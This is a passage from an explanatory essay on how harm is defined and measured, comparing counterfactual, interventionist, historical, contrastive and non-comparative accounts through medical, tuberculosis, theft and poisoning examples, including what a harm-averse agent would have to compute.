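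Sarvet and Stensrud have a stronger point about evidence. We almost never learn whether a treatment harmed a patient, saved her, or made no difference because she would have lived or died either way. Nobody can therefore check afterwards whether a harm-averse policy achieved its aim, whereas a hospital that adopts a policy to maximise survival can check the result by counting survivors.

They also give the exact condition, which earlier writers called gain equality, under which a trial is enough to maximise a counterfactual utility. The changes in score from treating a patient who would be harmed and one who would be saved, instead of leaving them untreated, must add up to the same total as the changes from treating one who would live either way and one who would die either way. With harm-penalised utility, the change is −(1 + λ) for the harmed patient, 1 for the saved patient and 0 for the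 other two, so the totals are −λ and 0. A trial is therefore enough when λ is zero, but in general it is not when λ is anything else.

### Mueller and Pearl's example

The computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl responded in 2023 with an example in which an interventionist analysis seems to overlook a deadly drug. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) describe and answer the example in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*. In a hypothetical trial among men, the drug lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points, so an interventionist would recommend it. The trial alone does not prove that the drug kills anyone who would have lived without it. Mueller and Pearl then add data on men outside the trial, who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Together, the two sources imply that 21% of men would die if they took the drug but live if they did not.

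Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the interventionist should have the second set of data too. It shows what men choose when left alone, which is a feature a doctor can ask about. Combining the sources gives the following death rates.

| | Share of men | Die if treated | Die if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose treatment | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Would refuse treatment | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| All men | 100% | 51% | 79% |

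Among men who would refuse the drug, treatment raises the death rate by 70 percentage points, which is a harm under the interventionist definition. These are also the only men the drug kills who would otherwise have lived. If doctors give the drug only to men who want it, 30% of all men die instead of 51%, and nobody is harmed under either definition.

Sarvet and Stensrud then prove that this agreement holds whenever treatment and outcome each have two values and the people inside and outside the trial come from the same population. Under those conditions, if the data prove that a treatment harms some patients counterfactually, they also prove that it does interventionist harm to some group, such as those who would refuse it, and vice versa. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that counterfactual reasoning is never strictly necessary for detecting harm.

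This is a good answer to Mueller and Pearl, whose example was about detecting harm, but it does not help in choosing between treatments 1 and 2. The trial figures do not prove that treatment 2 harms anyone, so neither method detects harm in them.

People who agree on the facts about harm can also disagree about what to do, because they give harm different weights. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2026), in the expanded version of *Quantifying Harm*, read Mueller and Pearl as suggesting that doctors should treat only if the probability of benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times the probability of harm. On this reading, Dawid and Senn's rule is the special case where λ is zero, and the objective of Richens and colleagues extends the rule to more than two treatments and outcomes. Suppose that a doctor must treat all the men or none of them, perhaps because they arrive unconscious. The drug saves 49% and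 kills 21%. An interventionist treats them all. A doctor with λ above 1.33 treats none, and 28 more men in 100 die.

### The tuberculosis cycle

Comparing treatments in pairs can lead in a circle, as the earlier case of three patients showed. Sawant and Stensrud argue that this can happen even to someone who knows every patient's potential outcomes. Their own example is a hypothetical one with three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. They rank six outcomes from worst to best and use the rank as the utility:

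1. death within a year
2. tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics
3. tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics
4. latent tuberculosis
5. cure with side effects
6. cure without side effects

With no treatment, one patient in six dies and the rest still have latent tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with the more resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure one in six, without side effects, and the rest develop the less resistant infection. Each option has an expected utility of 3.5, so none causes interventionist harm relative to another.

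Sawant and Stensrud compare the options in pairs and switch whenever a patient is at least as likely to be helped as harmed by the switch. The trial results alone show that at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and that at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. They also show that at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A clinic following this rule could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment.

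One set of potential outcomes that fits the trials looks like this. (The published appendix gives the third group a 6 for weak antibiotics, which would contradict the trial results, so it should be a 3.)

| Patients, out of 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

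The population is plausible, since patients who do well on one option tend to do well on the others, as we would expect if some people are healthier. Yet at every step of the cycle, four patients out of six are better off and two are worse off.

The cycle needs two things, and the first is a baseline that changes. If the default is always no treatment, strong antibiotics harm two patients in six and weak antibiotics harm four, so the treatments have a clear ranking. But standards of care change. Once strong antibiotics become the usual treatment, the next trial will probably compare new drugs with them, as the second trial does here.

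The cycle also requires a rule that counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses. At every step, four patients gain one unit each and two lose two units each, so the total benefit and the total harm are both four units. An agent that requires the total benefit to exceed the total harm never makes any of these switches.

Sawant and Stensrud recognise that the problem comes from treating small and large benefits alike. They also consider rules that give harm extra weight, citing Richens and colleagues as an example. But the rule they test multiplies the probability of harm by a weight w and compares the result with the probability of benefit. Under this rule, the clinic's choices for the patients in the table go in a circle for any w up to 2. Richens and colleagues instead weight the expected size of the loss. The two approaches are equivalent when the only outcomes are life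 and death, but differ when there are six outcomes.

A rule based on size cannot cycle, even if the baseline moves after every switch. Suppose that an agent replaces its current action with another only if the expected benefit is greater than 1 + λ times the expected harm, where λ is zero or more. By the harm-benefit theorem, benefit minus harm is the gain in expected utility, so the condition amounts to

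gain in expected utility > λ × expected harm.

The right-hand side is never negative, so every switch raises expected utility. An agent that keeps going up can't return to where it began.

The rule is also transitive. If it permits a switch from A to B and another from B to C, it permits a direct switch from A to C. The direct switch gains as much utility as the two steps combined and does no more than their combined harm, because no patient can lose more in the direct switch than she loses in total over the two steps. With two options, the rule makes the same choice as harm-penalised utility with the current action as the default. The tuberculosis case is therefore a sound objection to minimising the probability of harm pair by pair, but it doesn't apply to the measure that Richens and colleagues proposed.

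Interventionist harm is also transitive once there is a utility function, but the ranking of treatments depends heavily on which function is used. In Sawant and Stensrud's own example, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment comes last if the six outcomes have utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10. With utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order of treatments is reversed. Both scales rank the outcomes in the same way, so a clinic has to decide how much worse one outcome is than another before it can use either definition of harm.

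The size-based rule avoids cycles partly by ruling out switches. In the tuberculosis case, a clinic stays with whichever option it has now. In the original example, each treatment harms 16 patients in 100 relative to the other and benefits 16, so the rule never permits a switch between them either. A hospital that started with treatment 2 and took it as the baseline would keep it, although the measure was meant to explain why doctors should prefer treatment 1.

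## Other philosophical accounts of harm

Counterfactual harm compares two outcomes for the same patient, whichever default a hospital picks. Some philosophers compare the patient's condition with her earlier condition, some let the context determine what to compare it with, and others define harm without a comparison. Three cases show how these accounts differ.

The first is treatment 2, whose allergic reaction kills 20 patients in 100, ten of whom would have lived untreated. In the second, from Richens and colleagues, a thief takes half of someone's lottery winnings but leaves the winner rich. In the third, a couple conceive a child who has a painful genetic condition but a life worth living. If they had waited a few months, they would have had a different child. Nobody could have given this child a life without the condition, so it is hard to see how her parents' choice made her worse off,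 yet it seems to harm her. This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in 1984.

| Account | An event harms someone if | Deaths on treatment 2 that count | Theft from the winner | Conceiving the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | she would have been better off without it | 10 of 20 | Harm | No harm |
| Historical | it causes her to be worse off than before | 20 of 20 | Harm | No harm |
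| Contextual or contrastive | she would have been better off under an alternative that someone specifies | 10 against no treatment, 16 against treatment 1 | Harm, compared with no theft | No harm |
| Non-comparative | it causes pain, disability, death or another bad state | 20 of 20 | No harm | Harm |
| Event-based | it causes her to lose a basic good, or prevents her from gaining one | 20 of 20 | Harm if money is a basic good | No harm |
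| Hybrid | it causes her to be badly off, or worse off than before | Disputed | Harm | Harm |

### The same person without the event

Joel Feinberg, Justin Klocksiem and Neil Feit have all defended the counterfactual comparative account, which Richens and colleagues turned into a formula. Its main attraction is that it can explain why death harms the person who dies. Someone who dies painlessly at twenty suffers nothing afterwards, so her death does not put her in any bad state. But as Pitcovski explains, we can identify what she lost by comparing her death with the life she would have had.

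Under this account, the child is not harmed. The formula requires a utility for her under the default action, in which she does not exist. If we score non-existence as 0 and her life as 5, conceiving her has a harm of 0 and a benefit of 5. An agent using these numbers would not object to the conception, and would count every extra life worth living as a benefit. If we leave the utility of non-existence undefined, the formula gives no answer. Klocksiem argues that the account can handle the non-identity problem because context affects which counterfactual comparison is relevant. But there is no context in which this particular child would have had a better life. It may be simpler to accept that her parents did not harm her and ask whether they acted wrongly for some other reason.

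Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, objects that the account's verdicts about harm can conflict with our reasons for acting. Suppose you can throw a dart at either of two boards. Hitting board 1 wins $1,000, hitting the thin ring around it wins $1,200, and hitting board 2 wins $100. A miss wins nothing. You can hit either board at will, but not the ring. If you hit board 1, the closest alternative may be a throw that drifts into the ring. If you hit board 2, it may be a complete miss. In that case, the account implies that winning $1,000 harms you and winning $100 benefits you, although you have no reason to prefer the $100.

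This happens because each throw has its own baseline. Using the same default for both throws removes the problem, as it did for the cycle among three treatments.

Pitcovski's objection is harder to avoid. In the example, an army threatens to torture a whole town for life unless the townspeople execute someone by midnight. The townspeople hold a lottery, and Joseph loses and dies in agony from poison. To measure the harm of his death, we need to imagine that he did not die. If we imagine that someone else lost the lottery, we also remove the pain of the poison, which came before his death and is a separate harm. If we imagine that the poison failed, the army tortures Joseph along with everyone else, so his death counts as good for him.

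A structural causal model gives the second answer, because an intervention leaves earlier events as they were. The user can also block the causal path from Joseph's survival to the army's revenge. This compares his death with a case in which he suffers the poison, survives it and is not tortured, which isolates what he lost by dying. This application of path-specific harm works only if the user already knows which path to block.

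Pitcovski instead measures an event's harm by the good and bad states that the event explains. Risberg, Carlson and Johansson (2024), in *Pitcovski's explanation-based account of harm*, ask whether an event can explain a state's absence only if the state would have existed without the event. They argue that the account faces problems whether the answer is yes or no.

### The same person earlier

"Worse off" can also mean worse off than before. Many philosophers dismiss this reading because of a case that Unruh discusses. A doctor gives a dying patient a drug that slows her decline. She is worse off afterwards than before, so on this reading the doctor seems to have harmed her. Unruh replies that we should separate suffering harm from harming. The patient does suffer harm, but it doesn't follow that the doctor harmed her. In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) builds causation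 into the definition, so that an event harms someone if it causes her to be worse off than before.

Only the causal condition distinguishes the two treatments. Treatment 2 harms 20 patients in 100 and treatment 1 harms none, because those who die on treatment 1 die of the disease. This matches the intuition about doctors at least as well as the counterfactual account does, since it also counts as harmed the ten patients who died of the allergy but would otherwise have died of the disease. But Zhou takes no position on the correct theory of causation and relies on common-sense causal judgements, so a programmer would have to supply the test for causation.

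*More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2024) describes two cases in which Cesar's well-being starts at 0, rises to 10 and then falls to 1. In the first, a pill causes the rise and then partly wears off. In the second, his well-being would have risen to 10 and stayed there, but a pill lowers it to 1. Only the second pill harms him, yet any score based solely on levels of well-being over time would rate the two pills equally.

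The historical account also needs a baseline, as the counterfactual one does, because its verdict depends on which earlier moment is used for comparison. The lottery winner is worse off than on the day before the theft but better off than before buying the ticket. Unruh accepts that the appropriate moment can vary with the context.

Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* describes a boy who is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He ends up no worse off than he was while ill, yet she has clearly harmed him. Unruh answers, about a similar case, that the patient is worse off than before the illness and that prolonging it makes the harm more severe. Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested instead that the drug worsens the patient's prospects, which are part of how well off he is now. But his prospects before the drug consist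 of what would probably have happened without it, so this answer reintroduces the counterfactual comparison.

Repairs like this don't help with the child, who has never been better off. David Velleman, who defends a version of the historical account, accepts that such a child suffers no harm. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry, 2003) defends the more modest view that a worsening over time is necessary but not sufficient for harm, but this view also implies that the child is not harmed.

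### A comparison chosen for the occasion

Alastair Norcross thinks "this act harmed her" is incomplete. The complete statement is that the act was worse for her than one alternative and better than another, and we can usually tell from context which alternative the speaker means. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston defends the ordinary statement against Norcross.

A case from Johansson and Risberg shows the appeal of Norcross's view. Batman has two sets of golf clubs, one very good and one slightly better. He gives Robin the very good set, but if he hadn't, he would have given him the better one. The counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed Robin, which is hard to believe. For Norcross, the gift was worse for Robin than the better set and better than no clubs, and there is no further fact about whether it harmed him.

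A drawback of Norcross's account is that harm no longer provides a separate reason for or against anything. Carlson explains that Norcross accepts this because a consequentialist can compare the outcomes directly. An agent with a harm penalty also needs a measure of harm, since it has to determine whether to attribute 10 deaths or 16 to treatment 2. Richens and colleagues agree with Norcross that a question about harm has no answer until someone specifies the alternative, but they fix the alternative and penalize the difference in outcomes.

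Thomas Bontly contrasts both the cause and the effect with an alternative. In the version that Johansson and Risberg describe, one event rather than another harms a person if it causes one state rather than another, and the first state is worse for her. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use a similar idea in their formal definition. When a frail patient dies of the allergy, Treatment 2 rather than no treatment causes her to die of the allergy rather than of the disease. The drug has not harmed her if the two deaths are equally bad, but it has if the allergy kills her a month sooner, because she loses that month of life.

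The contrast improves on a simpler causal account, by which an event harms someone if it causes a state that she would have been better off without. Johansson and Risberg test the simpler account with a hundred fans who queue to cure Batman of a disease. The first 99 have identical pills, and the last has a pill that also tastes of strawberries, which would make Batman slightly happier. The first fan cures him. If Batman had not ended up at that exact level of well-being, he would have had the strawberry pill and been better off, so the simpler account implies that the first fan harmed him. If we instead compare the first fan's action with stepping aside, Batman loses nothing, because the second fan would have cured him with the same pill. But by that comparison he gains nothing either, although the first fan did cure him.

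The simpler account handles the child's case better. Conceiving her causes her condition, and she would be better off without it. A structural causal model with separate variables for her existence and her condition can represent this comparison, because we can change her condition while holding her existence fixed. No parent or doctor could carry out that intervention. Whether conceiving her counts as a harm in the model would therefore depend on whether its designer allows comparisons with impossible alternatives.

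### Bad states and lost goods

Elizabeth Harman's account of harm does not involve comparison with a better outcome. She holds that causing another person "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death" is enough for harm. Seana Shiffrin's account is also non-comparative, but she looks for what these states have in common. According to Rabenberg's *Harm*, Shiffrin holds that a harm is a condition so alien to a person that it clashes severely with her will.

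These accounts give the child's pain the same status as anyone else's, which is the strongest reason for adopting them. They also count all 20 deaths on treatment 2, if death is on the list. An account restricted to intrinsically bad states would not count a painless killing as harm, because being dead is not intrinsically bad.

Accounts that define harm as putting someone in a bad state have difficulty with theft from a lottery winner, who is not in a bad state afterwards. Unruh gives the similar example of a professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. Shiffrin is willing to say that a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars has merely lost a benefit. Unruh objects that people who lose something can often claim compensation, while people who merely fail to gain something usually cannot. If the billionaire's loss is not a harm, the claim to compensation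 needs a different basis.

With a list, a programmer must also decide where bad states begin. Richens and colleagues argue that this would require choosing a level of utility and treating everything below it as bad. They point out that Beckers and colleagues do something similar with their default utility, although that level can change from case to case.

Matthew Hanser defines harm by events instead of states. A person suffers a level-1 harm if she loses some quantity of a basic good, and receives a level-1 benefit if she gains some. She suffers a level-2 harm if something prevents her from receiving a level-1 benefit, and higher levels are defined in the same way. This account handles the case of the boy whose mother prolonged his illness, because although he lost nothing he had, she prevented him from regaining his health. The child with the genetic condition is again a problem, because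 she has lost nothing and, on a natural reading, nobody prevented her from gaining anything.

Richens and colleagues object that this definition cannot distinguish a death caused by a doctor from one caused by a disease, because both are losses of life. That is true of the definition of suffering harm, but we can add a causal test to it, as Zhou does with the historical account. The objection is more serious for the higher levels, because saying that the mother prevented a recovery is already a claim about what would have happened without her.

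### The hybrid account

Unruh proposes combining two of these accounts, so that a person suffers harm if she is badly off or if her well-being is lower than it was before. The first condition covers the child, and the second covers the lottery winner and the professor. Unruh argues that the two belong together because in both cases something has adversely affected the person's actual welfare, whereas someone who misses out on a benefit is worse off only compared with how she would have been if she had received it.

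Treatment 2 is a problem for the hybrid account. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg pointed out in 2023 that a dead person has no level of well-being. Her level therefore can't be negative or lower than before, so the hybrid account does not count death as a harm. Unruh offers three replies. Death might prevent benefits without strictly being a harm. It might make the last moments of life worse by removing the person's prospects. Or we could follow Harman and include death in the list of bad states. The first reply would leave an agent with no harm to count in either treatment. The second requires a forecast of the life the patient would otherwise have had. Only the third counts the 20 deaths directly, and it does so by stipulating that death is a harm.

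Measuring the harm brings further problems. As a first approximation, Unruh multiplies the well-being lost by the time it stays lost, so a drop of 50 units for ten years is a harm of 500. Suppose Cesar's pill raises his well-being from 0 to 10 for one year and leaves it at 1 for the next twenty. Measured from the peak, he suffers a harm of 9 × 20 = 180 after a benefit of 10, although the pill only ever helped him. Unruh replies that when Cesar is deciding whether to take the pill, he should compare its effects with the time before he took it. This is sensible, but the agent must then know what the pill does before it can choose the baseline.

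The two kinds of harm also cannot be added into one total. Suppose Ann's well-being has fallen from 15 to 5, while Bob's has always been −5. If we subtract Ann's loss of 10 from her remaining 5, she also scores −5, as though she were as badly off as Bob. Unruh rejects this calculation and keeps the two measures separate. An agent that maximises a single number would need a rule for weighing one against the other, which the account does not provide.

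In *害のハイブリッド説の批判的検討*, a Japanese critique of the hybrid account, Honma argues that Unruh's replies fail, that the account's two conditions remain separate ideas, and that the account leaves some cases indeterminate.

### Whether to define harm at all

In *Causal Accounts of Harming* (2022), Carlson, Johansson and Risberg criticise accounts that define harming as causing a bad state. Johansson and Risberg use several of the paper's arguments to show that each definition of "bad state" fails in some case. If the state has to be intrinsically bad, painless killing is harmless. If it has to be worse than the person's earlier state, the mother's drug is harmless too. If it only has to be worse than what would otherwise have happened, Batman harms Robin with his gift.

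Johansson and Risberg conclude that to harm someone is simply to affect her well-being adversely. They leave "adversely affect" undefined and rely on our grasp of it in other areas. For example, a stock market crash can damage the economy even if another event would have done the same damage. They concede that their analysis may be less illuminating than its rivals. It may well agree with our judgements more often than the rival analyses do, but only because it leaves those judgements to us, and a programmer needs them spelled out.

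One of their counterexamples to the counterfactual account also fails once we use a causal model. Robin is in intense pain, so an all-knowing being believes that he is. If the being did not believe this, Robin would not be in pain, so the belief seems to harm him. In a structural causal model, the pain causes the belief, so intervening to remove the belief does not change the pain, and the harm is zero.

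Ben Bradley argued in 2012 that the concept of harm should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning released. He required an account of harm to fit our judgements about cases, explain what harms have in common, explain why harm matters, and work with any theory of well-being. He thought that the existing accounts failed so badly that the concept itself was to blame. Johansson and Risberg answer that their own analysis meets these requirements. Zhou's 2026 survey of the field still describes significant differences over what counts as harm.

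A designer who agrees with Bradley and gives up the concept of harm could still use harm-penalised utility without calling the penalised losses "harm". For example, they could penalise an agent for killing people who would have lived, and defend the penalty by the difference between killing and failing to save. But if Bradley is right, the designer cannot rely on a correct definition of harm to decide which losses to penalise.

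### What an agent would have to compute

The counterfactual account requires a second outcome for the same person, to compare with the actual one. Norcross's view requires an outcome for every alternative action and a rule for which comparison to use. Bontly's view also requires a test of whether the action caused the difference in outcomes.

Although the other accounts appear to require less information, an agent using them can distinguish the two drugs only if it knows what caused each death. It is not enough for a hospital to record a patient's condition before treatment or check her condition against a list of bad states. Richens and colleagues argue that these accounts therefore need counterfactuals too, since formal tests of causation rely on them.

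In the two-treatment example, the causal question may still be easier to answer than the counterfactual one. Doctors can often recognise a fatal allergic reaction, and a hospital that records these reactions can count the deaths that treatment 2 caused without knowing which patients were robust. If the recorded outcome includes the cause of death, a penalty on those deaths is a factual objective. This works only when the drug leaves a recognisable trace. If a drug raised the rate of fatal heart attacks from 10% to 12%, examining each body might not show which deaths the drug had caused.

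The choice of account also changes the agent's decision. In the earlier variant where treatment 2 saves 90% of patients, an agent that penalises only the deaths of patients who would have lived without treatment switches to treatment 1 once λ passes 2, while one that penalises every death from the allergy switches once λ passes 1.

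## When the same loss would have happened anyway

Treatment 2 kills twenty patients in a hundred, but only ten of those deaths count as counterfactual harm, because the disease would have killed the other ten patients anyway. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using simpler cases, in which it is clear who did what.

Richens and colleagues use a robbery. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs. If she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. This is preemption, in which one cause produces a result and thereby forestalls a backup that would have produced it. Let A be 1 if Alice robs Bob and 0 if she doesn't, let E be the same for Eve, and let B be 1 if Bob still has his clubs. B is also Bob's utility. The equations are

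E = 1 − A

B = (1 − A)(1 − E)

In the actual case, A = 1, so E = 0 and B = 0. If we set A to its default of 0, E becomes 1 and B is still 0. The harm Alice caused is therefore max{0, 0 − 0} = 0. Eve did nothing, so she didn't harm Bob either. By this calculation, nobody harmed Bob, even though Alice stole his clubs.

The same thing happens in cases of overdetermination, where two or more causes act together and each would have been enough alone. Suppose Carol and Dan independently slip poison into Tom's drink at the same moment, and each dose is lethal. *Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) gives a version with two gunshots. Tom's survival is (1 − C)(1 − D), where C is 1 if Carol poisons him and 0 if she doesn't, and D is the same for Dan. Without Carol's dose, this is (1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 0, so she did no harm by the counterfactual definition. The same is true of Dan, yet Tom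 would have lived if neither had poisoned him.

These zeros would affect how a harm-averse agent behaves. If Dan poisons the drink with probability p whatever Carol does, her dose has an expected harm of 1 − p, so her penalty shrinks as she becomes surer that Dan will poison it. If each of them has something small to gain from poisoning the drink and is certain that the other will do it, neither has a reason to refrain, however harm-averse they are.

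### Accepting the verdict

Björn Petersson thinks the counterfactual comparative account doesn't need to be changed. Carlson and colleagues report his view that harming someone requires making a difference for the worse, which neither poisoner did. This view is consistent, but it denies harm in cases that most people would call obvious. These cases can't be dismissed as rare in medicine either, since half of the deaths from treatment 2 have this structure.

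Hanna argues that preemption doesn't obviously refute the account, because the account concerns overall harm and an act can still harm someone in some respect. This distinction helps with a case from Norcross, in which an angry coach who has learnt some restraint chokes a philosopher called Phil. If he hadn't choked Phil, he would have torn his arms off. Phil is better off overall than he would have been, but his throat is worse off. The distinction helps less with the robbery. Eve would have taken the same clubs, so if we apply the counterfactual test to each respect separately, Alice didn't leave Bob worse off in any of them.

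Hanna also changes the account for free actions. For these, it compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had performed no act of that type. Two acts are of the same type if they come from the same fundamental intention. The coach's fundamental intention is to hurt Phil. Without it, he would presumably have left Phil alone, so the choking counts as a harm.

In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman objects with a variation on the coach case. The coach now has the delusion that beating people with a baseball bat improves them. If he hadn't wanted to hurt Phil, he would have beaten him with the bat to help him, which would have been worse than the choking. Hanna's test then implies that the choking did no harm, although the only change is in what the coach would have done with a different aim. The test also fails in Bob's case, because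 Eve would still have robbed him if Alice hadn't intended to.

### Harm done together

Derek Parfit suggested another approach, which Neil Feit developed in 2015. On this view, neither poisoner harms Tom, but together they harm him, much as pearls can form a circle although no single pearl does. In a first version of the rule, a group of events harms a person if she would have been better off had none of them occurred, and if no smaller group within it passes the same test. The second condition excludes irrelevant events, since without it we could add a blackbird's singing to the two doses and say that the bird helped to harm Tom.

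This gives the right answer about the two doses. It also implies that the drug and the disease together harm a frail patient who dies of the allergy to treatment 2, because she would have lived if she had had neither. But a group can contain only events that occurred, and in the robbery example Eve never robbed anyone. We would have to group Alice's theft with something that did happen, such as Eve's plan to steal the clubs.

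Feit thought the rule was too narrow. If three people shoot someone and any two of the bullets would have killed him, each pair of shots counts as harmful but all three together do not, because a smaller group passes the test. So he added that any collection of harmful groups is itself harmful.

Carlson and colleagues show that this addition leads to a contradiction. A man with a terrible headache takes two painkillers. Either pill alone would have cured the headache, but the two together also give him mild heartburn. His well-being would be 0 with no pills and 10 with one, and it is 7 with both. He would have taken each pill whether or not he took the other. Each pill therefore harms him by 3, since he would have been at 10 without it, and so the pair harms him too under Feit's addition. But the pair also benefits him under the mirror-image rule for benefit, because he would have been at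 0 without either pill, and removing only one would not have made him worse off. The pair would then be both harmful overall and beneficial overall for him, which is impossible.

Magnus Jedenheim Edling revised Feit's account in 2022 to deal with preemption cases in which one harmful event depends on another. His version also implies that the pills both harm and benefit the man. Feit and Jedenheim Edling could avoid this result by denying that benefit and harm have parallel definitions, but someone who defines harm counterfactually has no obvious reason to define benefit any other way.

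Returning to the first version of the rule avoids the contradiction but creates a different problem. Suppose two people each inject Tom with a substance that is harmless alone, and the mixture kills him. He would have lived if either injection had been missing, so each person harms him. But each person alone then counts as a smaller group that passes the test, so under the rule the two do not harm him together. This is a serious failing, because it is hard to think of a clearer case of two people harming someone together. The individual harms also add up oddly, to 2 for this death and 0 for the death from two lethal doses.

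Carlson and colleagues describe a case, Late Shooter, that raises the most damaging objection for anyone who wants to hold agents responsible for being part of a group of acts that together cause harm. One man shoots another dead. A second man, who would have killed the victim if the first had not, then fires into the corpse. The two shots together harm the victim, because he would have lived if neither man had fired but would still have died if only one had. The second shot belongs to this harmful group even though it hit a man who was already dead, so belonging to such a group is a poor substitute for having harmed someone.

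Plural harm would also be of little use to an agent deciding whether to add its own dose, because the penalty is based on individual harm, which remains zero for each poisoner. A designer could penalise both agents for the death they cause together, but would then need a rule for dividing the penalty, and Late Shooter shows that an equal division can be unfair.

### Worse than nothing

Johansson and Risberg reviewed the repairs available in 2019 and concluded that the problem recurred even in versions of the account designed to avoid it. Immerman quotes this conclusion and offers a repair they had not considered. On his account, you harm someone if you leave her worse off than she would have been if you had done nothing.

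This deals with the case of the coach, because Phil would have gone home unhurt if the coach had done nothing. It no longer matters that the coach would actually have done something worse. The account also avoids finding harm where there is none. For example, someone cheers up a sad friend with kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which would have pleased her even more. The original account counts the kind words as harming her, but Immerman's doesn't, because she is better off than if the person had done nothing.

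Richens and colleagues can get the same results without adding to their definition. If the coach can leave Phil alone, choke him or dismember him, and the default action is to leave him alone, then choking him has positive harm, whichever option the coach would otherwise have chosen. Preemption is a problem for their definition only when the backup cause is outside the agent's control.

Immerman's account has trouble with those cases. He describes a gangster who kills a politician, knowing that a rival will do it if he doesn't. If the gangster had done nothing, the politician would have died anyway, so the account doesn't count the killing as harm. For the same reason, it doesn't count what Alice and the two poisoners do as harm.

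Immerman defends the verdict by comparing the case with other killings. Suppose that someone is about to die and I kill her in a slightly less painful way. He thinks I clearly don't harm her, which is why many philosophers accept assisted suicide. It would be strange if a slightly more painful death, matching the one she was facing, made my act a very serious harm. The argument has some force, but it relies on our imagining a merciful killer. If the gangster uses a slightly gentler method than his rival would have, many people will still say that he harmed his victim, and for them it isn't strange that he also harms his victim when the two methods are equally painful.

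For cases with several agents, Immerman resorts to assessing their actions as a group. In his example, two killers work as a team. One gives the victim a toxin that makes him unconscious and would later kill him in agony, and the other stabs him before he wakes. Each killer leaves the victim better off than if that killer had done nothing, because the toxin makes the stabbing less painful and the stabbing spares him the more painful death from the toxin. Immerman says that the two actions together harmed the victim, since he would have lived if neither killer had acted. Immerman leaves open whether each action is harmful in itself and how to divide the harm between them, which are the questions that the plural accounts had difficulty answering.

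### Which alternatives are relevant

Thieme (2024), in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, argues that the problem arises because the counterfactual account judges every act by the same criterion. In his view, a situation raises questions about what is good for a person, and only some of the available acts, the relevant alternatives, bear directly on those questions. He argues that we should focus on these alternatives when we assess harm and benefit.

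In the coach's case, it is natural to treat leaving Phil alone as a relevant alternative and dismembering him as an irrelevant one, but the account then needs a criterion for relevance. Immerman raises this difficulty for Norcross, who relies on "appropriate" alternatives without saying in detail how context determines which alternatives are appropriate. Such a criterion would not be enough in the robbery case. Even if the only relevant alternative is for Alice to leave Bob alone, Bob would still lose his clubs to Eve, so the account also needs a rule for disregarding what Eve would do.

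In *Actualism and Joint Harm* (2025), Thieme rejects the related assumption that, when we evaluate an act, we should hold fixed what else the agent would freely choose to do. Without that assumption, the coach can't defend his act by saying that he would otherwise have done something worse. But rejecting it doesn't by itself settle whether to hold Eve's choices fixed when we evaluate Alice's act, because the assumption is only about the agent's own choices.

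Thieme (2026), in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, goes further and argues that philosophers have misunderstood the importance of these cases by mostly treating them as counterexamples, in which the counterfactual account gives the wrong verdict. He thinks the cases show that harm and benefit involve a different kind of dependence called grounding, in which one fact holds in virtue of another. He argues that no version of the counterfactual account can meet this challenge, and he defends a new account that gives grounding a role.

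The two kinds of dependence differ in the poisoning case. The fact that somebody poisoned Tom holds in virtue of Carol's act and also in virtue of Dan's. It would still have held if only one of them had acted, so it doesn't depend counterfactually on either act. If harm requires grounding, a designer would have a new problem, because a structural causal model records how variables respond to changes but not which facts hold in virtue of which others.

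LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) discusses a paper by Adam Wingårdh, who criticises counterfactual accounts but thinks objections based on special cases have limited force.

### Holding Eve's conduct fixed

Richens and colleagues keep the counterfactual comparison but count only some of the ways the action affects the outcome. Alice's theft both deprives Bob of his clubs and stops Eve from taking them. The researchers argue that when we call the theft harmful, we mean its direct effect on Bob, regardless of its effect on Eve.

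To calculate path-specific harm, the user selects the causal routes to include. In the counterfactual calculation, each variable's inputs along the selected routes take the values they would have under the default action, and its inputs along the other routes keep their actual values. Y₀ is now the outcome in this modified model, and the rest of the definition of counterfactual harm stays the same.

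For the robbery, we block the route from A to E.

1. Eve's equation receives the actual value A = 1, so E = 1 − 1 = 0.
2. Bob's equation receives the default value A = 0, together with E = 0.
3. Bob's outcome is B = (1 − 0)(1 − 0) = 1.
4. The harm is max{0, 1 − 0} = 1.

So Alice harmed Bob by robbing him. In step 2, Alice leaves Bob alone but Eve behaves as though Alice had robbed him, which would never have happened. This is deliberate, but it means path-specific harm no longer measures how much better off Bob would really have been if Alice had not robbed him.

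Path-specific harm solves preemption but not overdetermination, so it doesn't work for the poisoners. Dan's decision doesn't depend on Carol's, so there is no path between them to block. The only path runs from Carol's dose to Tom's death, and the harm along it is zero because Dan's poison would still be in the drink without hers.

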